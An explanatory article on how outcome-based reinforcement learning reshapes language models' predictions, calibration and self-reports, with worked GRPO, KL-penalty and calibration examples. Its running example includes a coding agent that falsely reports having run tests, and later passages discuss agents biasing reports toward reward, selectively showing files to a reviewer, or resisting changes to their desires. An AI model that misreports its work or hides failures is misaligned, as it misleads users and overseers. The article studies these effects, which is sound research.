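# How outcome-based reinforcement learning changes what language models believe and report

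## How one network comes to predict and to act

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a developer scores the result of a language model's whole attempt at a task, and an algorithm makes similar attempts more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. Developers use this training to turn a program that continues text into an agent, which works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The same network chooses these actions and holds what the model has learned about the world, so training it to get better results can also change how accurately the model predicts, how confident it is, and how truthfully it reports on its own work.

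The example throughout is a coding agent that a user has asked to fix a bug. The agent reads the files, writes a patch, perhaps runs the tests, and then must say whether the patch works. Its answer is based on a prediction about what the code will do. The answer is also an action, because the agent writes it and training can make it more or less likely.

### Knowledge from predicting text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the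 average loss. The result is a base model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes it as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a stock of ready-made completions.

Grammar alone does not get the loss very low. Take a log in which a programmer edits a function and then runs the tests. The form of the next line is easy to guess, but whether it reads "passed" or "failed" depends on what the edited code does, and a model that captures something of the code's behavior will pay less for that line. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the point formal. Write an agent's history as one sequence of task, observation, action, next observation and so on. Predicting it token by token then means learning two conditional distributions:

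p(action, next observation | history, task) = p(action | history, task) × p(next observation | history, action, task)

The first factor is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The second is a world model, the ability to predict what will happen next given a situation and an action. For language agents, which operate in text, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as something that predicts the resulting web page, terminal output or user reply.

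Experiments are needed to show how good this implicit world model is. Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in a board game, as evidence that such training can produce internal representations of the state of the world. But Zhu adds that a model that produces plausible continuations may still predict unreliably under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. Fine-tuning on recorded transitions helps a good deal. In the Word2World study, which Li and colleagues review, models fine-tuned this way predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in two structured text environments.

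### The same weights as a policy

Post-training is everything done to a base model after pretraining. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the result. Some models skip the imitation stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards from rules that matched answers or executed code. All of these methods change the model itself rather than adding a detachable layer to a neutral core. Lin stresses that instruction tuning and RLHF modify the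 same weights that encode the model's knowledge.

For an agent, the procedure runs in a loop, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes its standard form. The model emits an action, such as a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the execution output. This repeats until the agent declares itself finished or runs out of turns. Tests then check the state of the environment and assign a reward of 1 or 0, regardless of the form of what the agent wrote along the way.

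*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for turning such rewards into weight changes. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group. For example, the coding agent might make four attempts to fix one bug, with hidden tests determining the reward.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Its closing report | Reward | Advantage |
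|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patches, runs the tests, sees them pass | "The patch works" | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Patches, runs nothing | "The patch works" | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Patches, runs the tests, sees a failure | "The patch does not work yet" | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Patches, runs nothing | "I ran the tests and the patch works" | 1 | +1 |

The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1, −1, −1, +1. (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division and would give +0.5 and −0.5.) Every token that the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of all the agent's tokens in attempts 1 and 4, including the useless ones, and lowers it for all the agent's tokens in attempts 2 and 3. To keep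 the step small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen reference model.

Attempt 3 ends with a true report of failure, and training makes its tokens less likely. Attempt 4 ends with an overclaim, a report that the agent's own record contradicts, and training makes its tokens more likely. Working agents do produce such overclaims. In a single training step, these changes depend on which attempts happened to be sampled. If the report doesn't affect the score, the changes to its wording cancel on average, because other attempts that reached the same point as attempt 3 but claimed success would also score 0 and become less likely when sampled. Training consistently favors one wording over another only if the reward depends on the wording, for instance because a person or a grading model reads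 the report.

A group of failed attempts does not necessarily correct the model. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero or close to it, so the group contributes almost nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). For example, if a model wrote four patches that all failed and gave a confident report on each, training on that group would barely change the model.

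### Leaving the environment's replies out of the loss

The sequence also contains tokens the agent did not write, such as test output, search results, and database rows. Developers usually mask these observation tokens, so the model still reads them as context but they add nothing to the loss. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, training without the mask would reward memorizing the contents of particular databases and contaminate the update with tokens the model never chose. In *Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, masking raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Natural Questions benchmark from 0.388 to 0.480 and also helped on the other six benchmarks.

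Masking keeps the reinforcement loss from biasing the world model toward predicting success. Without the mask, the loss would weight each terminal reply by the attempt's advantage, so test output from successful attempts would become more likely and output from failed attempts less likely. But masking also means that no term in the update penalizes the model if its predictions of the terminal get worse while its actions improve.

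Imitation training follows the same convention, with the standard method excluding observations as prediction targets. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Early in training, a step that improved the model's actions also tended to improve its prediction of observations. The gradients for the two tasks soon became nearly orthogonal, so progress on one no longer brought progress on the other. The model trained only on actions ended up predicting terminal feedback worse than the base model it started from.

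Prediction and action can share weights without constantly interfering. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model first to predict next states in a household text game and then to complete tasks there, and compared the weight changes from the two stages. They removed the part of the policy's change that lay in the 500 leading output directions of the world model's change. Success on familiar task types did not fall (it was 87.0% before the removal and 91.7% after). When they instead kept only the part that lay in the 500 leading input directions of the world model's change, success was still 83.6%. This suggests that the two kinds of training use much the same input features but write to largely different output directions. The study tested one small model in one simple environment, and showing where the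 weight changes lie does not guarantee that the model's predictions survive them.

### Agents that keep prediction apart

An older approach in reinforcement learning uses separate networks to predict and to act, so that training one to act doesn't change the other's predictions. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, describes systems with a world model and a controller. Gradients pass back through the world model to improve the controller, while the world model's own weights stay fixed.

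In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained separate networks to predict and to act in a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 drives by a random policy, then trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image, without giving either any information about reward. These two networks had about 4.8 million parameters in total. Only the controller, with 867 parameters, learned from the score, so a misleading reward could not change what the other two networks predicted.

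The Dreamer agents kept this division at larger scale. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while the agent learns its behavior, so the actor's gradients do not change the model's representations. The world model in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) learns to predict reward alongside images and the end of the episode. Its training penalizes errors in those reward predictions but does not favor high reward.

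Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), comes closest to a language model, because a single transformer (the network design that language models also use) supports both prediction and action. Its designers took several precautions. During reinforcement learning they froze the transformer and updated only small output modules for the policy and for the estimate of future reward. They prevented the task description from influencing the predictions, so the agent's forecast could depend on its actions but not on its goal. In the preceding stage they mixed ordinary recordings with recordings selected for accomplishing a task, and trained the predictions only on the ordinary ones "to avoid optimistic generations." Updating the whole transformer brought small further gains, but they note that this required keeping the prediction loss on to preserve the world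 model. The usual GRPO recipe for a coding agent has no equivalent precautions. Its penalty for drift discourages change in general and does not check predictions against what happened.

### Measuring what a model believes

Researchers can test whether training has damaged a model's beliefs by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, 70% of the patches it calls 70% likely to work will work. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose the agent gives 50 patches a 90% chance of working and 35 work, and gives another 50 a 20% chance and 10 work. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

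The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If a patch has a true chance p of working and the agent states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so honesty is the best strategy. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is also a proper scoring rule, which is the main reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and lengthy training should already have found such a simple adjustment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion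 by showing that a certain measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the loss as one rescales the model's probabilities, and that slope is zero when the loss is at a minimum. The argument holds only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned at length first.

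All this assumes that we can measure a model's beliefs, which researchers do in three ways. The first is to look at the probability the model assigns to tokens or to whole next states, such as the probability that the terminal will reply "passed" after the agent runs a test command. When an answer can be worded in many ways, Nakkiran and colleagues sample repeatedly, group the answers by meaning and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The second is to treat the model's own statements as its beliefs, as when it writes "the patch works" or "I am 90% sure." The third is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether the patch is correct, from the network's internal activations.

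An agent's written claims, its token probabilities and a probe of its activations can disagree for ordinary reasons. Written claims are part of the policy, so reward can change them without changing what the agent expects the terminal to show. This also applies to some token probabilities. The probability of "passed" in the terminal's reply is a forecast, but after reinforcement learning the probability of "works" in the agent's own closing sentence is a tendency to say something. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the bug, but this doesn't show that the agent uses that information when it acts or reports.

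### Three kinds of damage

A model's beliefs can also be wrong in more than one way, and an average error rate often doesn't show which. Suppose the agent judges two equally large batches of patches, a strong batch in which 80% of the patches work and a weak batch in which 20% do.

| Condition | Stated chance, strong batch | Stated chance, weak batch | Average stated chance | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
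| Before training | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lost predictive accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfidence | 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Reward-favorable shift | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 0.22 |

An agent that has lost predictive accuracy can no longer tell the batches apart, but its ECE is still perfect, so calibration figures alone cannot show that a training method is harmless. The overconfident agent still separates the batches, but its estimates are too extreme in both directions. Rescaling them against known outcomes would mostly fix this. A reward-favorable shift moves estimates toward the answer that earns more reward, whether or not that answer is true. Here success is rewarded, so the estimates for good and bad patches rise together, and their average climbs well above the 50% that work. Rescaling is less dependable in this case because the error may change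 when the incentives do.

When an agent is asked only how likely its own patch is to work, overconfidence is hard to distinguish from a reward-favorable shift, because both raise the estimate. An experiment can distinguish them by changing which answer is rewarded. If rewarding the agent for finding bugs makes it too pessimistic about the same patches, its estimates are shifting toward whichever answer is rewarded.

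## Theory: how reward can change what a model predicts

Suppose the coding agent has written a patch and is about to report on it. The model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "the patch works" and 0.6 to "the patch fails." Training shifts these probabilities toward the answer with the higher reward, while a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the shift. A short calculation gives the final probabilities.

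### The optimum under a penalty

Write p(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, q(y) for its probability after training, and r(y) for its reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(y)/p(y)] over answers drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximize is

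J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = β Σ q(y) log[p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)]

The product p(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its total, Z, and call the result q\*(y). Then

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*)

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q\*. The best distribution is therefore

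q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). This result is older than language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier and calls the exponential factor a pseudo-likelihood.

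Now let β be 0.5, and let the report "works" earn 1 whether or not it is true, while "fails" earns nothing.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward/0.5) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patch works" | 0.4 | 1 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| "The patch fails" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The odds of "works" have risen by a factor of e², about 7.4. Bayesian updating would require strong evidence for such a change, such as a test result 7.4 times as likely with a working patch as with a broken one, but the agent has run no test. The probability stays below 1 because, past the optimum, the penalty grows faster than the expected reward. J is 0.40 at the starting point, 0.63 at the optimum and 0.54 if the agent always says "works."

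The formula describes the optimum, but real training runs may stop well before reaching it or have no penalty at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty changed little compared with stopping once the model had moved a set distance from its starting point. β is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting model's accuracy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates that an optimum with 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it is right half the time.

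### Paying only for true claims

A natural fix is to give a reward of 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. Suppose the original 0.4 was well calibrated, so that 40% of the patches that look like this one to the model work, and the model cannot tell which. The expected reward is then 0.4 for saying "works" and 0.6 for saying "fails". These expected rewards replace the reward in the exponent, as in the version of the result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). The products are 0.4 × exp(0.8) = 0.89 for "works" and 0.6 × exp(1.2) = 1.99 for "fails", so the probability of "works" falls from 0.4 to 0.31.

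So even an accurate reward moves the probability away from 0.4. In general, it adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of a calibrated probability p, which pushes p further from one half.

| Old probability of "works" | "Works" always pays, β = 0.5 | True claims pay, β = 0.5 | True claims pay, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
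| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |

Rewarding the answer "works" whether or not it is true produces a reward-favorable shift, while rewarding correct answers produces overconfidence. Under the second reward, as β shrinks, the agent ends up always giving the more likely answer. This maximizes how often it is right, but a reader can no longer tell a patch with a 60% chance of working from one with a 95% chance.

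This example assumes that the model can't learn to tell working patches from broken ones. If something in the code does distinguish them, and the model can learn to detect it, the honest reward will raise the probability of "works" for working patches and lower it for broken ones. The model would then become more accurate as well as overconfident.

To make 0.4 the best answer, the developer has to ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, stating s when the true chance is 0.4 gives an expected penalty of 0.24 + (s − 0.4)². The penalty is 0.240 for stating 0.4, 0.248 for 0.31 and 0.425 for 0.83. Because it changes very little near its minimum, the incentive to correct small errors is weak. With β at 0.5, replacing "30%" with "40%" improves the expected score by 0.01, and the optimal policy raises the odds of "40%" over "30%" by only 2%. β must be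 much smaller for a scoring-rule reward to pull stated confidence close to the true probability.

All of these numbers describe what the agent writes. The optimum determines only the distribution of the rewarded outputs, so the model's forecast of the terminal's reply may still be 0.4.

### Collapse onto one answer

Some developers drop the penalty. The objective is then the expected reward alone, which is highest whenever the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Dymetman notes that if several answers are correct, a model that always gives the same one scores the same as a model that varies among them.

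The learning process itself breaks this tie. Suppose the agent chooses patches A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A and B work and earn a reward of 1, while C fails and earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6. In the simplest model, each patch has one adjustable score. A step of a policy-gradient method, such as GRPO, changes that score on average in proportion to the patch's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A gains 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, B gains 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and C loses 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A and B are equally good, but A gains twice as fast because the agent tries it twice as often. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simplified setting of this kind, GRPO and the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE both end with all the probability on a single answer if there is no KL penalty. *Expected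 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single answer to the expected-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, observed the collapse in a small transformer trained to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. The model first imitated random walks and then received a reward of 1 for each valid path. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until it produced only one path per pair. As variety fell, further training also lowered accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept its variety but reached lower training accuracy.

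Wang and colleagues also prove that the variety of the model's outputs keeps declining, on average, after the model stops making errors. Their algorithm reinforces every correct sample, so chance differences in what the model samples accumulate and nothing corrects them. This result does not carry over directly to GRPO, where a group of attempts that all succeed has zero advantage and causes no update. GRPO reduces variety while some attempts still fail.

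Even with a penalty, a model can concentrate its probability on one output. Dymetman built an example with 27 possible sequences of three symbols, of which nine were valid because their first and last symbols matched. The model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it could not represent the ideal spread over all nine. With β at 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal spread but produced more invalid sequences, and when β is small, the lost reward outweighs the reduction in the penalty.

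Researchers often measure a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree, so a model that has collapsed looks certain even if it has learned nothing new about the question. But a drop in variety does not prove collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that entropy, a standard measure of variety, also falls when a model merely stops giving wrong answers. If a model had four equally likely answers and drops the two wrong ones, its entropy halves while the correct answers stay as varied as before.

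### How an update reaches predictions that earned no reward

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for the penalized optimum over an agent's whole trajectory. Without masking, the formula would also shift the model's predictions of the terminal's replies toward rewarded ones. A forecast of 0.4 for "passed" would rise to 0.83 if a pass earned a reward of 1. Masking prevents this direct effect, but training can still change the forecasts indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for the forecasts and the unmasked tokens.

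Let θ stand for all the weights. A training step on a report y in context x, with advantage A and step size η, changes the weights by

Δθ = η A ∇log π(y | x)

where π is the model's probability and ∇ is the gradient, the list of how much each weight affects the quantity after it. For any other output o in any other context c, the change in log-probability is approximately the inner product of Δθ with that output's own gradient:

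Δ log π(o | c) ≈ η A ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(o | c)

Rewarding the report raises the forecast if the two gradients point in similar directions, lowers it if they point in opposite directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to trace how individual training examples had affected a model's predictions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise explains that when the product of two examples' gradients is positive, a step on one example reduces the loss on the other.

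A model with three weights shows how rewarding a report can change a prediction. Let the log-odds of writing "works" be w + u, and the log-odds of predicting "passed" from the terminal be w + v. The shared weight w might represent how sound the code looks, while u affects only the report and v only the forecast. Both probabilities start at 0.4. Rewarding one report of "works", with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1, adds 0.06 to both w and u. The report's probability rises to 0.429. The forecast's probability also rises, to 0.414, although the loss included no terminal output. If the report depended only on u, the forecast's probability would not have changed.

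In a real network, the overlap depends on the internal features that the two contexts share. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this overlap into two parts. The first depends on the similarity of the final feature vectors, from which the model computes token probabilities. The second depends on how changes deeper in the network alter those vectors. Across different samples, the average cosine similarity of the feature vectors was 0.61 in one model of about 3 billion parameters and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If none of the similarities is negative, the first part of the update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. Rewarding "works" after one patch would then favor "works" after many other patches, including bad ones. The second part can vary between contexts and may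 offset this effect, so the result describes a general tendency toward higher confidence but does not predict how any particular belief will change.

The approximation holds for one small step, but a related measurement suggests it can remain useful for longer. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the table of gradient products during fine-tuning and found that its magnitude changed while its pattern stayed nearly constant, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting pattern. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesizes that spillover between examples explains why certain hallucinations grow stronger after fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) measured the coupling from gradients and used it to predict when a model would keep giving honest verdicts.

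Zhang and colleagues measured nearly orthogonal gradients, which suggests that the coupling between actions and forecasts may be weak on average. But even if the average is near zero, training can still push a few predictions consistently in one direction. The forecast of whether a patch works is likely to be one of them, because it draws on the same evidence as the report. The push can occur only if the reward depends on the report's wording. Otherwise the changes to the wording cancel out on average, and so does their spillover onto the forecast.

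### Whether success should correct beliefs

Shared weights raise the design question of whether beliefs and actions should learn from the same signal. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, treats this as a case of credit assignment, the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that prediction has an easy version of this problem. If a learner is predicting a terminal's output and the terminal prints "failed," that output is the right answer, and the learner can adjust its prediction toward it. But an agent whose patch fails does not know which of its actions caused the failure or what reward the alternatives would have earned.

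Policy gradients get around this by crediting every action in an attempt and letting the mistakes in credit average out over many attempts in similar situations. A learner with a model of the world can do better. In Demski's example, a company with low profits can use its understanding of sales, quality and production costs to find the cause, and may rightly conclude that economic conditions were to blame. Similarly, a coding agent that knows the test server was down has no reason to abandon its patch.

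But if an agent uses its model of the world to interpret feedback, something must correct the model. Demski sees two opposite ways to do so. The agent can put success first and discard even a convincing model if acting on it keeps failing. Or it can revise its beliefs only according to how well they predict, so that the process that assigns credit to actions never changes them.

Letting success overrule an agent's model protects the agent against persuasive but useless theories, but it also means that any fault in the reward can distort true beliefs. An agent that gets more reward for reporting that the patch works has the same reason to revise its view of the patch as an agent that gets more reward because its view is right. Demski gives a historical warning from classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these collections of simple rules, each rule passed reward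 back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules could therefore accumulate reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

Judging beliefs only by their accuracy avoids this corruption, but Demski sees two problems with it. First, no agent can predict everything, so practical concerns have to determine which predictions matter and how much computation to spend on them. If reward can't influence the predictive part at all, the agent could spend its effort forecasting the exact timestamps in a log. Second, Demski conjectures that the separation between beliefs and goals could be unstable, because an agent that judges everything by one goal, including its own beliefs, might remove it. A fair objection is that an agent with almost any goal does better with accurate forecasts and so has a reason to keep the separation. This objection is weaker when a false belief,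 or the report that follows from it, earns the reward.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has proposed a definition of the protected kind of learning. An update is purely epistemic if it comes from self-supervised learning, so that it depends on whether things were true or false rather than good or bad. Pretraining on text meets this definition because the next token supplies the correction, but a GRPO step does not. Even rewarding true claims doesn't meet it, because truth then affects the update only through the reward, which is how a calibrated 0.4 became 0.31.

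Demski objects that learning from truth alone does not make a system a passive observer, because predictions can change the world. Suppose a reviewer merges any patch that the model rates as likely to be merged and rejects the rest. Forecasts of 95% and 5% would then both come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model makes. Byrnes agrees that some further mechanism must determine this, but regards it as a matter of preference that doesn't interfere with learning facts.

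Byrnes describes a matching architecture in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agent has a world model that learns from actions and observations, and a separate value function that learns from reward. Reward changes what the agent wants but not its model of the world. Byrnes does not present this design as safe, because an agent that understands it may try to stop the reward process from changing its desires.

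Byrnes's definition distinguishes between kinds of update, but in a language model the different kinds change the same weights. A developer could alternate epistemic updates with GRPO steps, but each would still alter the changes made by the other. Protecting the predictions would require precautions like those used in the Dreamer agents.

### Which beliefs reward protects

The argument for letting reward change an agent's beliefs is that the agent needs accurate beliefs to earn reward. An agent that misjudges its patches will submit broken ones and lose reward, so training should correct the misjudgment. Decision theory offers some support. *The Credit Assignment Problem* cites the complete class theorem, which derives probabilities from a willingness to accept any change that helps in some circumstances and hurts in none. The theorem gives a practical reason to have beliefs, but an agent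 can satisfy it with probabilities that are consistent and wrong.

Wang and colleagues supply some direct evidence from models they also trained on a block-stacking puzzle, in which a plan is a path through the possible arrangements. Models trained by imitation learned some of the legal moves in their training data poorly, especially rare ones. Further training with reinforcement learning improved their grasp of the legal moves. Earning reward depended on getting those moves right, and the models' own exploration supplied examples that the original data lacked.

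The opposing argument is that reward teaches a model only the distinctions that affect its actions. Suppose an agent can submit a patch immediately, earning 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. It can also test and repair the patch first, which always produces a working patch but reduces the reward to 0.8. Submitting immediately is better only if the patch has more than an 80% chance of working. A model that gives hopeless patches a 10% chance and promising ones 70% will test both, and so will a model that gives both 50%. The two models earn the same reward, although the second does not distinguish hopeless patches from promising ones. Reward corrects a mistaken estimate only if the mistake puts it on the wrong side of 80%. If the model gives a patch a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%, the agent submits it immediately and earns 0.7 on average, instead of the 0.8 it would have earned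 by testing.

If testing carries no penalty, the agent should always test, and its reward no longer depends on its forecast. Better tools can therefore remove the incentive to forecast well without them.

The path-finding experiment fits this argument too. The reward required one valid path for each pair of nodes, and the model eventually produced only one. It may still know the others, since a model can represent a path that it never writes. But accuracy on new pairs also fell, which suggests that the loss of variety harmed more than the outputs on the training pairs.

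A reward also may not teach a belief, even when the model needs that belief to earn it. Wang and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible action. They showed theoretically that when only the final outcome earned reward, the estimates for different intermediate steps would converge to the same value and erase the map of the network. In the experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding individual steps restored the map. An outcome reward can therefore destroy knowledge that success depends on, although Q-learning differs from GRPO, so the result may not carry over to current language models.

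Neither argument implies that unused knowledge must disappear. Even without a reward to protect it, a belief will survive unless something disturbs it, such as spillover from other updates. A short run with a strong penalty may disturb very little. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) starts from the finding that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, keep more of their earlier knowledge under reinforcement fine-tuning than under supervised fine-tuning. The risk of decay therefore grows as training gets longer and narrower.

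The two claims make different predictions about a model after outcome training:

| What to measure | If success keeps beliefs true | If reward keeps only what action needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that decide rewarded actions | Hold or improve | Hold or improve |
| Forecasts that no rewarded action uses | Hold or improve | May drift, more so with longer training |
| Confidence far from any decision threshold | Stays calibrated | May lose calibration |
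| Unaided forecasts after training with free tests | Hold or improve | May get worse |

To tell the claims apart, researchers have to measure predictions that the agent had no reason to use, not just the forecasts that determine its rewarded actions.

Both claims also concern beliefs that guide action, and neither implies that the agent's reports will stay accurate. An agent rewarded for saying "works" can still benefit from privately knowing that the patch is broken, for example when it chooses which files to show a reviewer. Suppose its private estimate that the patch works also rises, then falls when "fails" becomes the rewarded answer. Neither the need for true beliefs nor the decay of unused ones explains that change. More likely, the reward biased the report, and the estimate became biased too because it depends on the same weights.

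## Training experiments: predicting text and next states

The predictions most at risk are those that earn no reward, such as predictions of the next word in someone else's text. An assistant trained through RLHF earns reward for its own answers, not for predicting how an encyclopedia article continues. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such assistants still predict text as well as the base models they came from.

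### Text prediction after RLHF

The comparison covered two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and the RLHF models developers had made from them. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among ten tokens each time. The nine test corpora included web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models' release, instructions and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models consistently predicted worse than their base models, even on the conversations, which resemble what developers train assistants to produce.

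Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further to predict text from each corpus. The gap remained, so this small amount of training did not restore what the RLHF models had lost. This shows that the knowledge was not easy to recover, but it may still have been in the models.

Higher perplexity could come from overconfidence alone. In a test of this possibility, Llama 2 models guessed the last word of narrative passages, and the score was the number of wrong words each model ranked above the right one. Making all probabilities more extreme leaves their order unchanged, so overconfidence would not affect this count. The count was still higher in the RLHF models, rising from 7.6 to 10.0 at 7 billion parameters and from 6.2 to 8.6 at 70 billion, so they had lost some predictive accuracy. But the share of words guessed correctly barely fell in the larger model (67.6% to 66.5%), so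 most of its loss was in how it ranked the harder words.

Their explanation is that an agent needs to be able to predict what it will do later. A plan for an answer hundreds of tokens long is useless if the later tokens don't follow it. A base model spreads its probability over the many ways a document might continue, while an agent does better by narrowing them. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the RLHF model repeated the same phrases in the same order. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt. When the RLHF model continued its own text, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. On text by humans, it was slightly less certain than the base model.

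Li and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is fundamental for a model of fixed size. But the argument only requires an agent to predict its own words confidently. Because the context usually shows who is writing, a model could in principle do that and still make properly uncertain predictions about what others will write.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reward, because developers usually train a model by imitation before RLHF. Predicting an article also doesn't test the forecasts an agent needs to make, such as what the terminal will print after a command.

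### Training a model to predict, to act, or both

Xu and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own versions. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as looking at a pillow under a desk lamp.

The prediction stage used about 16,000 recorded steps of the starting model's own play. Given recent observations and an action, the model reasoned briefly and predicted the next observation in writing. A separate, frozen model converted the predicted and actual texts into vectors, and the prediction earned a reward of 1 if the vectors were similar enough. This method comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026). The policy stage used GRPO with a reward for completing the household task. One version of the model went through only the prediction stage, another through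 only the policy stage, and a third through both in sequence.

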